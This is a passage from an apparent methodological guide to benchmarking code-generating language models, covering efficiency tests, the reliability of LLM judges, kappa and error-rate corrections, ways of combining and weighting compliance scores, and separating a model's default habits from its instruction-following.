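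COFFE's main score, efficient@1, is the share of attempts that are correct and need fewer instructions than the best reference solution. DeepSeek Coder V2 had the highest score on single functions, 47.0%, and solved 79.9% of the problems. The 14 models that Peng and colleagues tested date from 2024 or earlier and have since been replaced. The instruction counts are so precise that a program fails if it needs 0.1% more than the reference, just as it would if it needed ten times as many, though few users would notice the smaller difference. The score also uses a fixed standard, since the prompt doesn't state how fast the code has to be.

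### Tests with stated limits

Chambon and colleagues observe that work on efficiency also mostly scores code on running faster or using less memory in a fixed setting. Researchers were still using COFFE in 2026, sometimes after cleaning it. *Multi-level Code Optimization via Mixture of Prompts* (2026) removed 64 COFFE problems that also appeared in other collections. It kept only 707 of the 1,000 problems in EffiBench, an older efficiency benchmark, because the reference solutions to the rest didn't pass all their own tests. An index like RACE's would be meaningless for a problem whose reference solution is broken.

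Memory has received less attention than speed. *BEST*, a benchmark presented at ICML in 2026, has 440 tasks that test both, with phones, sensors and embedded systems in mind.

An evaluator can turn any problem with two good references into a test of a stated limit. In the RACE example, one reference takes 2 seconds and 80 MB, and the other takes 10 seconds and 20 MB. One prompt could allow 3 seconds and 100 MB, and another 12 seconds and 30 MB. Each demand is feasible because one of the references meets it, with enough room that ordinary noise won't change the result. The candidate at 4 seconds and 60 MB fails both tests, although it scores 75 for time and 33 for memory on the corrected index. It would pass for a user who allowed 5 seconds and 64 MB.

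## Judging demands that no program can check

Suppose a user asks for the pair-finding function with comments that explain the reasoning. A model that writes nested loops might put either of these comments on the inner one:

```python
for j in range(i + 1, len(numbers)):  # start after i so a number never pairs with itself
for j in range(i + 1, len(numbers)):  # start after i because the list is sorted
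```

The upper comment gives a real reason. The lower one is false, because the list can be in any order, and it would mislead a reader more than having no comment. A verifier can check that the loop has a comment of at least five words and that some of those words don't appear in the code. Both comments pass these checks, and telling them apart requires understanding the program.

A request to "keep it simple for a beginner" has the same problem. A program can check that a function avoids recursion and has at most three levels of indentation, but not that a beginner would understand it. These checks could also reject code that a beginner would understand, since a short recursive function can be easier to follow than the loops that replace it. A program should therefore fail code only for breaking a condition that the demand implies. For example, if the user asks for comments that explain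 the reasoning, a program can fail code that has no comments, and no judge needs to look at it.

A check can run as code without verifying the quality it is named after. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried to predict people's choices using programs and using written criteria that a language model applied. One program scores the plot of a short story by its paragraph structure and rising density of verbs. It always gives the same story the same score, but a dull story could score well.

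Even running a project's tests isn't conclusive. In the Consul project, about 96% of reported regressions were false, largely because the tests were unstable. Spangher and colleagues excluded Consul. They label the remaining test results by how well repeated runs support them, and never call them "verified".

They also found that programs and written criteria captured different things about pull requests, which are proposed changes to a software project. The most predictive programs checked whether a change applied cleanly and broke or fixed any tests. The most predictive written criteria included whether the message said what had changed and why, and whether the change had a single purpose. Given one accepted and one rejected pull request, the programs ranked the accepted one higher 57.6% of the time, the written criteria 61.5%, and the two together 63.2%. Guessing would be right 50% of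 the time, and a prediction based only on which project the request came from was right 70.6% of the time. So a judge with written criteria adds to what programs can measure, but the two together still explain little of what maintainers accept.

### Three ways to score the remainder

One option is to compare the model's code with a reference edit. In 2024, NoFunEval did this for some of its requirements, using a variant of BLEU that measures how closely a model's changes resemble a developer's. Once a reference exists, each comparison takes almost no compute. But similar wording is a poor guide to what a comment means, just as it is to whether code works. Suppose the reference is "start after i so a number never pairs with itself". The comment "skip earlier positions to avoid using one element twice" has much the same meaning but shares no words with it, while "start after i so a number always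 pairs with itself" shares nine of its ten words and means the opposite.

Human raters understand the code, but they are expensive. For the CIFE benchmark, Gunnu and colleagues tested 14 models on 1,000 tasks with about seven demands each, which required about 98,000 verdicts on compliance. At one minute per verdict, that would take one person around 40 working weeks. Raters also disagree about loosely defined qualities. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026), 12 people rated explanations of why programs had failed, and they were never unanimous about whether an explanation was brief enough. Experienced developers may also be the wrong people to judge whether code is "simple for a beginner", because they have to guess what a beginner would find hard.

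Using a model as the judge is much cheaper than using people, but it still takes time and compute. *VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) used QwQ-32B to score responses while training another model. Running on eight high-end GPUs, the judge took about 180 seconds to score a batch of 512 responses, roughly 80% of the time for each training step.

They also measured where judges and programs succeed. Each judge or program had to pick which of two responses better followed an instruction. The instructions were for general text rather than code. *Hard* constraints covered length, format and keywords, and *soft* ones covered style and content.

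| Method | Hard constraints | Soft constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Programs only | 60.6% | 13.2% |
| Judge only | 31.5% | 48.1% |
| Programs for hard constraints, judge for soft | 61.3% | 48.1% |

Scores can fall below 50%, presumably because a method gets no credit when it can't separate the two responses. The judge did worst on length and keywords, which a program can check by counting. This supports using programs for those constraints and a judge for soft ones, but even on soft constraints the judge picked the right response less than half the time.

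Benchmarks for coding agents, such as *MTAC-IFBench*, now often divide the work this way. *Harness-IF* adds a label for demands that only people can assess, and currently leaves those demands out of its scores. This avoids unreliable verdicts, but the scores don't measure some of the demands that users may care about most.

### One judge for everything

CIFE uses a single model, GPT-4o-mini, at nearly every stage, including judging the answers. Its 1,000 Python tasks come from four existing collections, which include real conversations with ChatGPT and exercises that use data-science libraries. For each task, GPT-4o-mini picked the relevant categories of demand from a list of 13, such as error handling, security and documentation. It extracted any demands already in the task, wrote five to ten new ones, and filtered the combined list, with some help from human annotators.

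The filter was supposed to keep demands that are atomic, relevant and objective. Human experts rated a sample of them, and the average ratings for these qualities were between 4.82 and 4.92 out of 5. The paper's worked example, a web service that manages an inventory, is less reassuring. One of the seven demands it keeps is to validate inputs "to prevent injection and preserve data integrity", which is at least two requirements. Another is to handle a missing product "gracefully". The filter removed a demand for clear comments, which does need a judge, on the grounds that it wasn't objectively checkable for every task. It kept a demand to use the Flask library, which doesn't need a judge because a program could check the imports.

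GPT-4o-mini judged compliance. It received the instruction, the full list of demands and the code, and returned a reason and a true-or-false verdict for each demand. Two professional developers checked a sample. Gunnu and colleagues report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Kappa was 0.84 between the two developers and 0.83 between the developers and the judge.

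Those are good figures, but the paper doesn't give the sample size or break the agreement down by category, so the judge could be excellent on imports and poor on security. Kappa also doesn't show which kind of mistake the judge makes. If the people and the judge each passed 90% of demands, a kappa of 0.83 would mean that the judge wrongly failed about 2% of the demands that the code met and wrongly passed about 15% of those it didn't. If each passed half, both error rates would be 8.5%.

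The verdicts on correctness are weaker still. GPT-4o-mini read the code and labelled it completely correct, partially correct or wrong, without running it. Gunnu and colleagues argue that unit tests don't scale to open-ended tasks, which is fair for tasks like building a small web service. But 362 of the tasks come from BigCodeBench and DS-1000, which have tests. Some of the added demands, such as rounding the output, would break those tests, but many wouldn't. The paper gives no figure for how well the correctness verdicts agree with human judgments or test results.

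The two verdicts may not be independent either. Under the correctness prompt, the judge decides whether the code follows "the provided instruction". If that means the version with the demands merged in, code that breaks a demand could lose credit in both verdicts.

Favouritism is another possibility. The two highest-scoring of the 14 models, o3-mini and GPT-4o, come from OpenAI, as does the judge. They may well deserve their places, but agreement figures for each model would be needed to rule out a bias. (All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have replaced them.)

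### When judges reject good code

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, tested whether judges can assess correctness by reading. They took more than 700 tasks from HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs, a collection of small programs with known bugs, and paired a correct program with a buggy one for each task. Five models then judged whether each program met its description. One prompt asked only for a yes or no, another also asked for an explanation, and the last asked the model to explain and fix the code if the answer was no. These are the percentages of correct HumanEval programs that each judge rejected:

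| Judge | Yes or no only | With an explanation | With an explanation and a fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2 | 58.5 | 73.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2 | 34.1 | 36.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6 | 23.2 | 34.1 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9 | 31.1 | 48.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3 | 86.6 | 84.1 |

Every judge was stricter when the prompt also asked for a fix than when it asked only for a verdict. Adding only a request for an explanation had mixed effects. GPT-4o accepted 4 of the 164 buggy HumanEval programs with the shortest prompt and none with the longest, but the number of correct programs it rejected rose from 43 to 120.

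The exact rates are not very stable. In a later experiment with the same kind of prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 46.0% of the correct HumanEval programs, up from 36.0%. Gemini's rate fell from 34.1% to 25.0%, about the same as with the shortest prompt. All five judges are from 2025 or earlier, so current models may do better.

In nearly half of the 4,190 wrongful rejections that Jin and Chen classified, the judge claimed that the program's logic was wrong, often without giving an input on which it would fail. In another 14%, the judge relied on a requirement that the task didn't contain. A judge checking compliance with "explain the reasoning in comments" might likewise fail a program for lacking docstrings, which the user never requested.

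These results don't show that judges should avoid reasoning, because in the longest prompt the model gives its verdict before its explanation. CIFE's output format puts the reason first. An evaluator could try both orders on the same labelled sample and keep the one with fewer errors.

Jin and Chen reduced wrongful rejections by running the original program and the judge's proposed fix on tests. If both passed and behaved the same, the fix was unnecessary, so they overturned the rejection. The average rejection rate for correct HumanEval programs fell from 54.8% to 16.3%. This procedure can't check demands for comments, because adding a comment doesn't change what a program does. It would overturn every rejection for a missing comment, including the correct ones.

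### When judges want something different from users

Even a judge that understands the code may value different things from the person who asked for it. Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, had 13 judges predict which of two model outputs developers had chosen in the course of their work. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The best judge in each setting was right 68% of the time for code completions, 56% for edits and 67% for chat.

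Those figures exclude the many cases in which a judge changed its choice when the two outputs swapped places. Counting these cases as errors lowers the accuracy of Atla Selene 1, the most accurate judge for chat, from 67.4% to 24.4%, which implies that it answered consistently on only about 36% of the examples.

Developers don't always agree with each other either. The majority vote of a group of annotators matched the original developer's choice on 83% of completions, 67% of edits and 70% of chat examples, with 30 examples per setting. With so few examples, the 67% could easily be off by 15 points, so the best judge for edits may not be far behind people.

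The judges' mistakes followed patterns. In chat, they gave more weight to explanation than developers did, and less to details specific to the developer's problem. For completions and edits, they gave too little weight to whether the code was explicit and clear. Judging against a stated demand is easier because the judge doesn't have to infer what the user wants. But a demand like "explain the reasoning" still leaves room for taste, and a judge biased toward long explanations could pass comments the user would find tiresome.

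A judge that sees one program at a time can't favour whichever comes first, but if it scores on a scale, small differences in the score mean little. *Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM* (2026) compared three older judges with a human annotator on qualities other than correctness. The best judge had a kappa of 0.64 when scores within three points counted as agreement, and 0.38 when they had to be within one point. A pass-or-fail question about one demand doesn't require such fine distinctions.

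How much the judge has to read also matters. Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, compared three judges with the majority vote of three people on 200 runs by coding agents:

| Question | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the agent do what the task required? | 72.0% | 68.5% | 70.5% |
| Did it read the right files? | 96.5% | 85.0% | 85.0% |
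| Did it change its environment unnecessarily? | 92.5% | 98.0% | 74.0% |
| Did it waste computing resources? | 93.5% | 98.0% | 48.0% |

Do and colleagues attribute the low agreement in the top row to the need to follow every action through a long log and work out the combined result. Gemini's average over the four questions is 88.6%, which overstates how well it judges whether an agent followed its instructions.

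### Validating a judge

An evaluator needs a labelled sample for each kind of demand, such as explanatory comments, simplicity or meaningful names. At least two people should label each item separately, using the same written pass condition as the judge and without seeing its verdict. If the labellers can't agree, the demand is probably too vague to score, and rewriting it will help more than changing the judge.

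*ANCHOR* compared its judge with people who had reviewed code for large projects, using 480 checklist items balanced across ten categories and three levels of difficulty. The judge agreed with them on 89.4% of the items (kappa 0.78) and did worse on the harder relations between instructions. Even so, the ranking of agents on the human-labelled items correlated at 0.96 with the judge's full ranking. A judge that makes this many errors can still rank agents well, provided its errors don't favour some agents over others.

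The sample also needs enough failures to show how often the judge passes code it should fail. If models meet 90% of demands, a random sample of 200 contains only about 20 failures, which is too few. The evaluator can add more by damaging compliant programs, for example by replacing a true comment with a false one.

Next, the evaluator counts the two kinds of error separately. *CheckerBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents write code-analysis tools, publishes the counts needed to do this. Its judge was Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model. Pooling its 400 decisions to accept or reject an agent's work gives:

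| | People accepted | People rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge accepted** | 267 | 18 |
| **Judge rejected** | 14 | 101 |

The judge rejected 14 of 281 acceptable pieces of work, a false-fail rate of 5.0%, and accepted 18 of 119 unacceptable ones, a false-pass rate of 15.1%. The overall agreement of 92% does not show that the false-pass rate is three times the false-fail rate.

Agreement also needs correcting for chance, because a judge that accepted everything would have agreed with people on 70% of these decisions. Cohen's kappa makes the correction:

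$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, 0.92, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if the judge accepted the same share of the work but chose it at random. The judge accepted 285 of the 400 and people accepted 281, so *p*ₑ is (285 × 281 + 115 × 119) / 400², or 0.586. Kappa is then 0.81. A judge that accepted everything would have a kappa of 0.

### What a 5% error rate does to a score

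When a task counts as a success only if the code meets every demand, a false-fail rate of 5% can substantially lower a model's score. Suppose a model meets all seven demands on every task, and the judge wrongly fails each one 5% of the time, independently. The model would get credit for only 0.95⁷, or about 70%, of tasks, although the judge would still pass 95% of the individual demands.

Uncertainty about the error rate grows in the same way. With 14 errors in 281 cases, the actual false-fail rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. The perfect model's score could then be anywhere from about 81% down to 56%.

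The judge's errors may also cluster, because the way a particular program is written may lead the judge to wrongly fail several demands at once. In the extreme case, all its errors would fall on the same 5% of tasks, and the perfect model would score 95%. To find out how much errors cluster, people have to label every demand for each program they check, rather than one demand per program.

One remedy is for a person to recheck the failed verdict on each task where the judge marked exactly one demand as failed. In the example with independent errors, these are about 26% of tasks, and correcting them raises the perfect model's score from 70% to 96%. This takes about 260 human verdicts per 1,000 tasks, instead of the 7,000 needed to check every demand. But rechecking only failures corrects false fails and not false passes, so it can make a weaker model look better than it is.

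For the average share of demands met, the evaluator can correct the score directly. If the judge passes a share *q* of the demands, with a false-fail rate *a* and a false-pass rate *b*, the true share is

$$p = \frac{q - b}{1 - a - b}$$

With the rates from *CheckerBench*, a judge that passed 90% of demands would imply that the code really met about 94% of them.

This works only if the error rates hold for the model under test. Suppose two models meet all seven demands every time, but on each demand the judge wrongly fails 2% of one model's code and 8% of the other's. The models would then score about 87% and 56%. The labelled sample should therefore include code from every model in the comparison, with enough from each to detect a difference in error rates that large.

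## Combining the verdicts into a score

After the checks, the evaluator has one verdict on correctness and one on each demand for every task. The method used to combine these verdicts can change which model ranks first.

### Four measures

Each task has one program, which is judged correct or incorrect and judged to meet or miss each of the task's demands. *Average compliance* is the share of a task's demands that its program meets, averaged over all tasks. *Strict compliance* is the share of tasks on which the program meets every demand. The *joint score* is the share of tasks on which the program meets every demand and is also correct.

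$$\text{Average} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{1}{k_i}\sum_j a_{ij}, \qquad \text{Strict} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \prod_j a_{ij}, \qquad \text{Joint} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i c_i \prod_j a_{ij}$$

*Functional regression* is the relative loss of correctness when the evaluator adds demands. If a model's pass@1 is *S*₀ without demands and *S*ₖ with *k* of them, then

$$FR_k = \frac{S_0 - S_k}{S_0}$$

A fall from 50% to 45% is a regression of 10%. A negative regression means that the model solved more tasks with the demands than without them.

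Here are invented verdicts for two models on five tasks. Each task demands docstrings, short lines and a memory limit, in that order.

| Task | Model A: demands | Model A: correct | Model B: demands | Model B: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ✓ ✓ ✓ | Yes | ✓ ✓ ✓ | Yes |
| 2 | ✓ ✓ ✓ | No | ✓ ✓ ✓ | Yes |
| 3 | ✓ ✓ ✓ | No | ✓ ✓ ✗ | Yes |
| 4 | ✗ ✗ ✓ | Yes | ✓ ✗ ✓ | No |
| 5 | ✗ ✗ ✓ | Yes | ✗ ✓ ✓ | No |

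Suppose that without any demands, A solved three of the tasks and B solved all five. The four measures are then:

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average compliance | 11/15 = 73% | 12/15 = 80% | B |
| Strict compliance | 3/5 = 60% | 2/5 = 40% | A |
| Joint score | 1/5 = 20% | 2/5 = 40% | B |
| Functional regression | (3 − 3)/3 = 0% | (5 − 3)/5 = 40% | A |

A scores higher on strict compliance because it misses requirements on only two tasks, while B misses one requirement on each of three tasks. But B has the higher joint score because two of A's fully compliant programs don't work.

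A scores better on regression even though both models end up with three correct programs, because regression compares each model only with its own results without demands. The same thing happens on SWE-IF's contest problems. GPT-4o-mini solved 22% without demands and 25% with five, a regression of −13%. o4-mini fell from 81% to 71%, a regression of 12%, but still solved far more problems than GPT-4o-mini.

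CIFE, with about seven demands per task, shows how far apart the other three measures can be:

| Model | Average | Strict | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 96.7% | 84.0% | 72.0% |
| GPT-4o | 92.4% | 65.6% | 47.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.4% | 63.8% | 31.0% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 90.8% | 60.7% | 35.5% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 82.4% | 39.3% | 15.2% |

In Gunnu and colleagues' results, the six models with average compliance above 90% had strict compliance scores from 59% to 84%, so the gap between the two measures is large. Their summary says that strong models exceed 90% on average compliance but reach only 39% to 66% on strict compliance. However, the 39% belongs to Granite, whose average is 82%, and the range leaves out o3-mini's 84%. Qwen3-8B scores higher than Mistral Small on both compliance measures but lower on the joint score, because the judge considered only 49% of its fully compliant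 programs correct, against 58% of Mistral's.

All the models in this section date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have replaced them.

### Why strict scores fall as demands are added

If a model meets each of *k* requirements independently with probability *p*, it meets all of them with probability *p*ᵏ, which shrinks as *k* grows. A drop in the strict score, which counts only responses that meet every requirement, is therefore not evidence that a longer list confuses the model.

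Zhong and colleagues tested SWE-IF with one to five demands per task, so the formula can be checked against their results. In this table, each "predicted" value is the rate to its left raised to the fifth power.

| Model and tasks | Rate with one demand | Predicted strict score for five | Rate per demand when given five | Predicted strict score for five | Actual strict score for five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
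| Claude 4 Opus, practical tasks | 88.8% | 55% | 85.6% | 46% | 46.8% |
| GPT-5, contest problems | 82.2% | 37% | 82.8% | 39% | 41.0% |

Claude's score is 8 points below the prediction from its one-demand rate. Nearly all of that gap comes from a three-point drop in how often it met each demand when it had five to meet, which compounds when the five rates are multiplied together. GPT-5 had no such drop, and its strict score was slightly above both predictions.

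The formula can also fail because the chance of meeting a demand varies. Differences between the demands within a task make the strict score lower than the formula predicts, and differences between tasks make it higher. For example, if a model meets 82% of demands overall, the formula predicts a strict score of 37% on tasks with five demands. If every task has four demands that the model meets 90% of the time and one that it meets 50% of the time, its strict score is only 33%. If it meets every demand on half the tasks, and each demand 64% of the time on the other half, its strict score is 55%.

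Both patterns may be present in SWE-IF. On practical tasks, GPT-5 met 94% of demands about program logic but 69% of those about documentation, and its strict score was 2 points below the score predicted from how often it met each demand when given five. The other six leading models were even closer to their predictions. On contest problems, all seven scored above the prediction, by 0.5 to 5.3 points, so their failures probably clustered on particular problems. Five of the seven also met each demand slightly more often when given five than when given one, so their strict scores fell only because they had to meet all five at once.

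SWE-IF attaches the same number of demands to every task, but many benchmarks give harder tasks longer lists, so a failure could come from the task's difficulty or the number of demands. *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) avoided this by using the same 500 short Python problems with one to six style demands, such as a licence notice, a docstring and a maximum line length. Strict compliance fell as the number of demands rose, but correctness stayed fairly stable.

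Testing every combination of demands is impractical, since a set of 30 contains 142,506 groups of five. Harada and colleagues instead fitted a logistic regression that estimates the chance of meeting every demand from the number of demands alone. Its predictions for combinations left out of the fitting had an error of about 10%, and around 300 samples were enough to fit it for code. That is accurate enough for planning a test, but the regression gives the same estimate for easy and hard groups of the same size.

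RACE's results with several demands are much lower. Zheng and colleagues added two to five demands to contest problems, choosing from naming, length, comments, number of functions and efficiency. With all five, almost every model's joint score approached zero. Zheng's group had used the joint score since 2024, although Gunnu and colleagues later described theirs as the first measure of its kind.

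Ordinary failure rates don't seem high enough to explain this. On RACE's separate tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet met about 95% of naming demands, 70% of length demands and 85% of comment demands, and 60% of its contest programs were correct with the right number of functions. Those rates multiply to 34%, before counting efficiency. The style rates come from short exercises, and commenting every line of a long contest solution makes it harder to stay within a length limit, which may explain part of the gap. The efficiency demand may also have been very hard to meet. RACE normally scores efficiency from 0 to 100, and the paper doesn't state the score a program needs to count as compliant.

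### What the demands cost in correctness

Zhong and colleagues measured average regression over 31 models on SWE-IF's practical tasks. When the prompt listed all the demands together, regression rose from 2.5% with one demand to 5.8% with five. In step-by-step editing, where the model first solves the task and then receives the demands one at a time, it rose from 3.2% to 9.3%. On contest problems, they kept 24 models because the others too often failed to return a complete answer. With five demands, regression in the tables for these problems averages 6.6% for a single prompt and 9.9% for editing.

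These averages come from demands that had passed a filter favouring disruptive ones, so everyday requests probably cost less. They also hide large differences between models:

| Tasks | Model | Regression, one prompt | Regression, editing | Strict, one prompt | Strict, editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practical | Claude 4 Opus | −2.1% | 3.8% | 46.8% | 42.1% |
| Practical | GPT-5 | 1.9% | 5.5% | 34.4% | 48.5% |
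| Practical | o4-mini | 9.6% | 8.1% | 41.3% | 41.8% |
| Contest | Claude 4 Opus | 9.0% | 2.3% | 35.2% | 43.7% |
| Contest | GPT-5 | 6.8% | 9.0% | 41.0% | 50.1% |
| Contest | o4-mini | 12.3% | 15.9% | 27.2% | 32.6% |

Zhong and colleagues conclude that a single prompt preserves correctness better, while editing improves compliance. Editing did raise strict scores, by 3 to 4.5 points on average for practical tasks and about 8 for contest problems. The conclusion about correctness is less secure, because on contest problems five of the seven leading models, including Claude 4 Opus, lost less correctness with editing than with a single prompt. Solving a hard problem first and tidying the program afterwards may well be easier than doing both at once.

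A user choosing between the two methods needs the joint score, which SWE-IF doesn't report. Correctness *C* and strict compliance *S* only put limits on it:

$$\max(0,\ C + S - 1) \ \le\ \text{Joint}\ \le\ \min(C, S)$$

With five demands in one prompt, GPT-5 got 45.6% of practical tasks right and fully complied on 34.4%. Its joint score, the share of tasks on which it did both, could be anything from 0% to 34.4%. If correctness and compliance were independent, the joint score would be about 16%, compared with 21% for editing. Editing would then score higher despite its greater regression, but confirming this requires the verdicts for individual programs.

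Compliance also depends on the order of the demands. Averaged over the 31 models, compliance on practical tasks with a single prompt was 76% for the first demand on the list, 72% for the third and 74% for the last. With editing, it was 75% for the first demand, 73% for the second and 79% for the last.

Later edits sometimes undo earlier ones, which helps to explain why models meet the last demand most often. For example, adding a docstring could push a line over its length limit. o4-mini met the first demand on 88.5% of practical tasks right after receiving it, but on only 81.4% after four more rounds. SWE-IF shuffles its demands for each task, so no single demand benefits much from its position. An evaluator who always used the same order couldn't separate a demand's difficulty from the effect of its position.

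### Demands that depend on one another

Some requirements make sense only if the program meets another requirement. Suppose a user asks for a function named `restock`, and also asks that `restock` take one argument, that `restock` use a `while` loop, and that every line be short. The model writes a suitable function but calls it `refill`. A lenient judge might pass three of the four requirements, failing only the name, for an average compliance of 75%.

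Yan, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *CodeIF*, introduced a measure for such cases. It gives credit for a demand only if the program also meets the demands it depends on. If *D*ᵢⱼ is the set of those prerequisites, then

$$\text{Rigorous} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{1}{k_i}\sum_j \left(a_{ij}\prod_{m \in D_{ij}} a_{im}\right)$$

The program now fails three of the four demands because of the wrong name. It gets credit only for keeping its lines short, so it scores 25%. That is fair if other code has to call `restock`, but harsh if the user can quickly rename the function. The evaluator also has to decide which demands depend on which. CodeIF used a language model for this.

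Another of its measures divides the longest unbroken run of demands that the program meets by the total number of demands. The example scores 75% because the program meets the last three of the four demands. If the name came third on the list, the same program would score 50%. This measure is useful when the order matters, as with a sequence of steps. Otherwise, a program's score can rise or fall because of how someone arranged the list.

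CodeIF has 1,200 tasks in Java, Python, Go and C++, with an average of 12.9 demands each. A version of GPT-4 judged compliance. These are some of the results:

| Model | Strict | Average | Rigorous | Longest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 44.4% | 72.7% | 69.2% | 65.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.4% | 82.1% | 76.4% | 71.2% |
| GPT-4o | 38.3% | 74.8% | 68.9% | 65.0% |

Claude leads on strict compliance and DeepSeek on every other measure, so their ranking changes with the measure, as it does for the invented models A and B. On tasks where Claude fell short, it met about 51% of the demands on average, while DeepSeek met about 69%. A user who needs everything right might prefer Claude, and one who expects to fix a few details might prefer DeepSeek.

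With 13 demands per task, the independence formula predicts strict scores of about 8% for DeepSeek and 2% for Claude, which are far too low. Failures must therefore be heavily concentrated on some tasks. Some tasks may be harder, and an answer cut off at the limit of 4,096 tokens could fail many demands at once. The judge also gave its verdicts on all of a program's demands in one reply, so its overall assessment of the program may have influenced them all.

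### Which programs and demands to count

An evaluator could measure compliance only on correct programs, because users have little use for the others. In the invented example, this changes A's strict score from 60% to 33% and B's from 40% to 67%, which reverses their ranking again. But it also scores each model on a different set of tasks, the same problem as with Codestral's results on BigO(Bench).

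It is better to calculate compliance over all programs and report the joint score beside it. Compliance then measures whether the model follows the user's requirements, and the joint score measures whether the user gets a usable program. The evaluator should separately record answers that contain no code, as with code that doesn't parse, because an empty file would pass a line-length check.

*Harness-IF* allows a third verdict, not applicable, so that programs don't pass demands that never applied to them. For example, if a demand specifies how to name exceptions, 80 of 100 programs never mention an exception, and 12 of the other 20 meet the demand, the score is 92% when the 80 count as passes and 60% when they are left out. For strict compliance, the evaluator can drop inapplicable demands from the product, but should then report how many remain per task, because a model that triggers fewer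 demands has an easier test.

When tasks have different numbers of demands, the score also depends on how the evaluator averages. If one program meets both demands of its task and another meets five of ten, the mean per task is 75%, but the pooled share of demands met is 58% (7 of 12). The mean per task is better for measuring how well a model fulfills users' requests, and the pooled share is better for measuring how often it meets individual demands.

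### Weighting the demands

Most scores count a missing docstring as heavily as a broken memory limit. An evaluator can instead give each demand *j* a weight *w*ⱼ and divide the total weight of the demands a program meets by the total weight of all demands. In the invented example, counting the memory limit three times raises A's average compliance to 84% and leaves B's at 80%, which moves A ahead of B.

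The user should set the weights, for the same reason that the user has to decide how much memory use matters. If nobody states any weights, the mix of demands in the benchmark determines them. Demands about program logic make up 42% of those on SWE-IF's contest problems, and Kimi K2 met only half of these. It met 65% of all demands, against 77% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On documentation alone, Kimi K2 leads by 73% to 54%, so a user who cared mostly about documentation would choose it despite its lower overall score.

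Yan and colleagues suggest separating hard constraints, which a model must obey, from soft guidelines, which allow some flexibility. An evaluator can also score the two separately, using strict compliance for the hard constraints and average compliance for the soft guidelines. This avoids having to decide how many docstrings would make up for exceeding a memory limit. In the example, A stays within the memory limit on all five tasks and B on four, so a user with a small device could choose A without comparing the rest.

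### Reporting uncertainty

A strict score *s* on *N* independent tasks has a standard error of about √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*N*). Claude 4 Opus's score of 46.8% on 1,140 practical tasks therefore has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points and a 95% interval of roughly 44% to 50%. For average compliance, the evaluator can draw 1,140 tasks at random from the original set, allowing repeats, recalculate the score, and repeat this a few thousand times. The spread of the resulting scores shows the uncertainty. The formula doesn't work for average compliance with *N* set to the 5,700 individual verdicts, because verdicts on the same program tend to be correlated.

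Zhong and colleagues ran four Gemini models five times each and found standard deviations in pass@1 that were mostly below 0.35 points. These deviations measure the randomness in a model's answers, but not how much the score would vary with a different set of tasks. Intervals based on either source of variation leave out the judge's errors, which can lower a strict score far more than an average one.

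Regression needs a paired comparison, since the same tasks appear with and without demands. Claude's regression of −2.1% means it solved 12 more tasks out of 1,140 with five demands than with none. If 56 tasks went from wrong to right and 44 from right to wrong, that gain would be weak evidence that the demands helped, because 100 changes in random directions would typically leave a difference of about 10. o4-mini solved 57 fewer tasks, which would be well beyond chance with a similar number of changes. The percentage alone doesn't allow this check, so evaluators should publish how many tasks changed in each direction.

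### A minimum set of numbers

| Report | What it reveals |
|---|---|
| Pass@1 without demands and with them, on the same tasks | How much the model can solve, and how much correctness the demands cost |
| Average compliance, overall and for each demand | How reliably the model meets a single demand, and which ones it misses |
| Strict compliance | How often a user who states several demands gets all of them |
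| Joint score | How often the user gets a correct program that needs no changes to meet the demands |

Each number needs an interval and the number of tasks behind it. Strict and joint scores also need the number of demands per task.

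## Telling obedience from habit and memory

A model that always writes snake case passes every test that requires it, even if the requirement has no effect on what the model writes. This doesn't matter to a user who wants snake case, but the next user may want camel case. To predict whether the model will comply, an evaluator has to know its *default habit*, the style or method it uses when nobody asks for one. Memory can mislead an evaluator in a similar way, because a model's training may have included the test's answers or practice on the same kinds of requirement.

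### Asking for opposite things

The remedy for habit is to run each task three times and compare the results:

1. Give the model the task with no demand, and record the style it uses.
2. Give it the same task with the demand.
3. Give it the same task with the opposite demand.
4. Report how far each demand moved the model from its baseline, and the share of tasks on which it met both demands.

Here are invented results for 100 tasks. A "mixed" program uses both styles.

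| Prompt | Snake case | Camel case | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demand | 96 | 2 | 2 |
| Asks for snake case | 97 | 1 | 2 |
| Asks for camel case | 50 | 40 | 10 |

Average compliance over the two demands is 68.5%, even though the model fails most users who want camel case. The average is even more misleading when most of a test's demands match the model's habits. If the model meets nine demands 97% of the time and one demand 40% of the time, the average is 91%.

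Asking for snake case raised its use by only one percentage point, but there were only four points left to gain, so the small rise doesn't show that the model ignores the request. Asking for camel case raised its use from 2% to 40%, so the model responds to naming requests, but unreliably.

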